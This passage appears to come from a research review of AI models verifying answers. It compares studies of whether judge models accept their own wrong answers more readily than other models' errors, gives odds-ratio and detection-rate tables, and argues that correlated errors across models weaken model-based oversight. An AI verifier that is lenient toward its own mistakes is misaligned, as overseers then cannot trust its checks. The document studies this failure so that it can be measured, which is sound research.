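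If suppressing the checks a model makes while solving also shrank the self-checking term, the second and fourth explanations would be partly the same. On present evidence, the difference in scores certainly contributes, and these checks are the most plausible reason for the near-zero gains of Qwen3 and DeepSeek. The own-error effect may also have grown independently, but this is unproven.

### Six models judging frozen mistakes

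Jin and colleagues designed their study to isolate the own-error effect. Six vision-language models, with roughly four to eight billion parameters, judged one another's saved wrong answers to medical questions in a fresh context, without being told which model had written them. The statistical model described in the previous section separates the own-error effect from general leniency and from differences between the generators' errors. The models' similar sizes also limit the false penalty.

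All six models accepted their own errors more often than the verifier and generator effects predicted. The second column below gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of accepting a wrong answer rise when the verifier wrote it. The last two columns come from a smaller follow-up with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They show how many percentage points more often each model accepted its own answers than other models' answers, after similar adjustments.

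| Verifier | Odds ratio, wrong answers | Extra acceptance, wrong answers | Extra acceptance, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |

If a model accepts 71% of its own errors, an odds ratio of 8.53 means that it accepts 22% of equally convincing errors by other models. It is then about three times as likely to accept its own errors, not 8.53 times. A ratio of 2.32 would correspond to accepting 51% of other models' errors. These gaps apply to a typical question. The average difference across questions is smaller (17.6 percentage points in the follow-up) because some errors are accepted by nearly every verifier and others by almost none.

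Models were also more lenient towards their own correct answers, by 10.5 points on average. Much of the effect is therefore a general tendency to accept their own answers, though this leniency was 7.1 points greater for wrong answers than for correct ones (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0). A large part of that difference comes from Gemma-4. Without it, the average difference falls to 3.3 points, and no single model shows a clear difference on the odds scale after correction for multiple tests.

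When a verifier filters answers, accepting more of the correct ones only partly offsets the harm from accepting more of the wrong ones. Suppose a verifier accepts 70% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones from a generator that is right half the time. Filtering then raises accuracy by 8.3 points. If the verifier accepts its own answers more often by the average amounts in the follow-up, the rates rise to 80.5% and 67.6%, and the gain falls to 4.4 points.

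A likely cause is that the model repeats its mistake. Jin and colleagues took 1,503 wrong answers and had the models solve the questions again without seeing those answers. The new answer was right in 8.3% of cases, repeated or was compatible with the old error in 75.7%, and was wrong in another way or unresolved in the rest. Checking answers by re-solving produced a higher false acceptance rate than ordinary verification on all five datasets, ranging from 83% to 95% compared with 68% to 76%.

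If repeated mistakes cause the own-error effect, its size depends on how often other models make the same mistakes. Suppose a model repeats its error 76% of the time and a typical other model makes the same error 50% of the time. If both verify by solving the problem again and comparing answers, the own-error effect is the difference, 26 points. If the other model makes the error 65% of the time, the effect shrinks to 11 points, even though the error is harder for the models as a group to catch.

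Models' errors seem to be growing more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors also become more similar as models become more capable, using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. A shrinking own-error effect would therefore not always be good news, because it could mean that a second model shares too many of the first model's errors to be much of a safeguard.

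### Three judges and one planted error

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, found almost no difference between how models judged their own errors and how they judged other models' errors. They studied systems that answer questions from supplied passages. For each question, they changed one fact in every passage that stated it, such as changing a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to a 35% rise. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages, then judged all the answers against the original passages without knowing about the change. The main analysis covers 275 questions whose alterations passed five validity checks.

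For each answer that repeated the planted error, the researchers compared the model that wrote it with two other judges, subtracting the other judges' average detection rate from the writer's. The overall difference was −0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to +1.7. A model may therefore miss slightly more planted errors in its own answers than other judges do, but probably no more than about three more in every hundred.

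The differences for individual models are less reliable, because they include each judge's general strictness. They were −3.8 for GPT, −3.7 for Grok and +6.0 for Gemini, whose interval excludes zero. Gemini also caught more errors in other models' answers than GPT or Grok did, so its positive difference is not evidence that it is harder on itself.

Removing row and column effects solves this. The table gives the detection rates, with the residuals in brackets.

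| Judge ↓ / Generator → | GPT-5.4 | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% (−0.5) | 81.6% (+1.7) | 83.2% (−1.2) |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.8% (−0.9) | 79.6% (−0.4) | 85.8% (+1.3) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% (+1.4) | 85.0% (−1.3) | 90.6% (−0.1) |

The diagonal residuals are −0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, all smaller than any residual off the diagonal. They slightly understate an own-error effect, because each diagonal cell is included in its row and column averages. Estimating the row and column effects from only the six off-diagonal cells gives own-error effects of −1.0, −0.7 and +0.1 points. These average −0.5, in line with the comparison on matched answers.

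The result was different for answers that avoided the planted error, which judges flagged 4.3 points less often when they had written the answers themselves (interval −6.6 to −2.0). This may mean that judges missed more real errors in their own work, not just that they raised fewer false alarms. A person who reviewed 25 of the apparent false alarms found that 22 had identified some other real error and none was clearly false.

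Selvam and Ghosh attribute the gap to a mismatch between labels and task rather than to leniency, because their labels covered only the planted error while the judges were asked to find any error. However, if most of the flags were right, fewer flags could mean more missed errors. The judges flagged about 19% of these answers overall, so a 4.3-point difference is substantial. The reviewer found no missed errors among 31 unflagged answers, but that sample is too small to rule out a difference of this size. The study may therefore contain a modest own-error effect for errors the researchers did not plant.

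### Why the two studies may differ

The choice of scale does not explain the different results. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, judges caught about 83% of planted errors in other models' answers. The lowest odds ratio that Jin and colleagues found was 2.32, meaning that a judge's odds of accepting an error were 2.32 times as high when it had written the answer itself. Applied to the judges in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, that ratio would lower detection from 83% to about 68%, and the interval excludes a drop close to that size.

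The origin of the errors is a better explanation. A model that wrote "35%" had copied it from an altered passage and had no misconception of its own to repeat. When the same model later read "48%" in the original, it was in the same position as the other judges. The models in the medical study made their own errors, and whatever led them to misread an image was still present when they looked again. The planted errors therefore test whether judges favour their own style or wording, and the near-zero result suggests that these three do not, at least when checking facts against a source.

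The verifiers also had different evidence across the studies. The original passages state the correct fact in words, so a judge only has to find the contradiction. The medical verifiers had the image, but they had to extract the relevant fact from it, which the model had already failed to do. Their verdicts depended only weakly on the details that separate right answers from wrong ones. When Jin and colleagues replaced the image with a similar one, models still accepted 74% of the wrong answers and 80% of the correct answers they had accepted with the original image.

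In a test about the position of a marked region, models gave the correct verdict in 48% of attempts without help and in 57% when the prompt included the coordinate they needed. When the prompt instead included an accurate but irrelevant coordinate, they were correct in 44% of attempts.

The researchers based a checking method on this finding. The model identifies a visual difference between its answer and a rival answer, checks the image for that difference without seeing either answer, and then decides which answer the observation supports. False acceptance fell from about 73% to 40%. Balanced accuracy also rose, from 55.5% to 61.2%, so the method did more than make the verifier stricter. The researchers did not test whether the method also reduced the own-error effect relative to other verifiers.

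The studies also used different kinds of models, small open ones in one study and large commercial ones in the other. To separate these explanations, researchers could have both groups of models judge natural and planted errors, with and without a written source that settles the question. If the origin of the errors matters more, the large models should show an own-error effect on their natural mistakes. If the evidence matters more, a written source should remove the effect for both groups.

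Training a model on its own mathematical solutions without an answer key is closer to the setup in the medical study, because the model has to find natural errors with the same knowledge that produced them. The setup in *Eval-Pair Matrix* is closer to having a model compare a summary with its source.

Both studies hid the author's identity, but many real systems do not. Labels can change scores even when the text stays the same. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that all ten judges tested scored text labelled as their own higher than text labelled as another model's. Without labels, excluding two judges that were poor at telling good texts from bad removed the evidence for self-preference in average scores.

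Authorship labels may matter less when a model judges whether an answer is correct. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) kept the code the same and changed only the stated author. The two judges were no more lenient towards code labelled as their own. The only effect that survived correction for multiple tests pointed towards harsher verdicts when that label was true.

Zhang also had the two judges assess each other's faulty programs, but could not establish whether they treated their own differently, because two models are too few. Once verifier and generator effects are removed, a two-by-two grid leaves only one independent number, which could reflect an own-error effect or any other interaction between the judges and the programs. A three-by-three grid leaves four such numbers, and the six-by-six grid in the medical study leaves 25, which is enough to estimate a separate own-error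 effect for each model and still check whether the additive model fits.
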